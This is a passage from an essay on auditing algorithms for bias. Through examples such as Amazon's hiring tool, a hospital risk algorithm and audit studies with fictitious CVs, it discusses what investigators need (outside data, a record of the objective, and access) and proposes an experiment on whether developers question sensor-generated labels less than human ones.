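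Amazon's abandoned hiring program shows how this would work. It marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". An auditor could delete the word "women's" from one application, leave everything else alone and compare the two scores. If the second score were half a star higher, the word would account for the difference. The auditor could repeat this with 10,000 applications in an afternoon. But testing one word can't show that a program is unbiased. Amazon's program also penalised the names of women's colleges, which the auditor would have to think to test separately.

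Researchers can test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications. In one experiment that Bigman and colleagues cite, white-sounding names got 50% more responses than Black-sounding ones on equivalent CVs. That is strong evidence of discrimination among employers as a group, but it can't show why a particular manager rejected a particular applicant. Researchers can't find out by sending that manager the same application under a different name, because the manager will remember it.

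In a later version of their argument, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the benefits "do not happen automatically" and depend on appropriate requirements. At least three conditions have to be met, and the cases in earlier sections show that one is often missing.

An investigator looking for bias needs the algorithm's data and also some data it never used. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, found the hospital algorithm's bias by comparing its scores with patients' later medical records.

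Auditors also need a record of the objective. The hospital algorithm had an explicit one, so the researchers could test other targets. But a record of the target doesn't explain why anyone chose it. An auditor who saw only the final code would not know that a data scientist had picked kidney function because it was easy to predict. When a system has several rewards, as GPT-4o did, the auditor also needs their weights.

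The third requirement is permission to examine the system. Dodge and colleagues could rerun C4's web filters because the makers had published them, but Bigman and colleagues note that companies usually keep hiring algorithms and similar systems private. Even if a company could easily test its own program, a rejected applicant may be no more able to examine it than to examine a manager's thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore make a good case for giving investigators access, but their argument doesn't justify assuming that automated decisions are already easier to check.

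Rerunning also repeats only the calculation, so it can't correct an oximeter reading that was wrong when the hospital stored it. The argument is strongest for rules, thresholds and choices of target, and much weaker for errors made when a device took the reading or someone decided whom to record.

### From decisions to training data

Almost all these experiments concern decisions about people, mainly in hiring, where there is an obvious victim and someone to blame. Sensor logs and automatic labels have neither. People were less outraged at an algorithm because it seemed to have no motive, and they might be even less suspicious of a sensor for the same reason. This is plausible, but no experiment described here tested it.

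The participants also differ from the people who build AI systems. Most were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a short story, whereas a developer may work with a dataset for months and has a professional reason to look for errors. But technical knowledge alone may not make developers more alert to bias. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm, though the sample was small and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. An engineer can also check data carefully and find the fault without feeling outrage.

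Two cases from real development work fit the view that automating data collection hides bias. A participant in a study by Guerdan and colleagues encountered a preference for "hard data", and OpenAI overruled its expert testers. But neither case had a comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have questioned similar results from human raters.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give several hundred developers the same dataset, with scores for one group 4 points too low. They could tell half the developers that human raters had produced the scores and the other half that a sensor had, then count how many in each half compared the groups before training a model.
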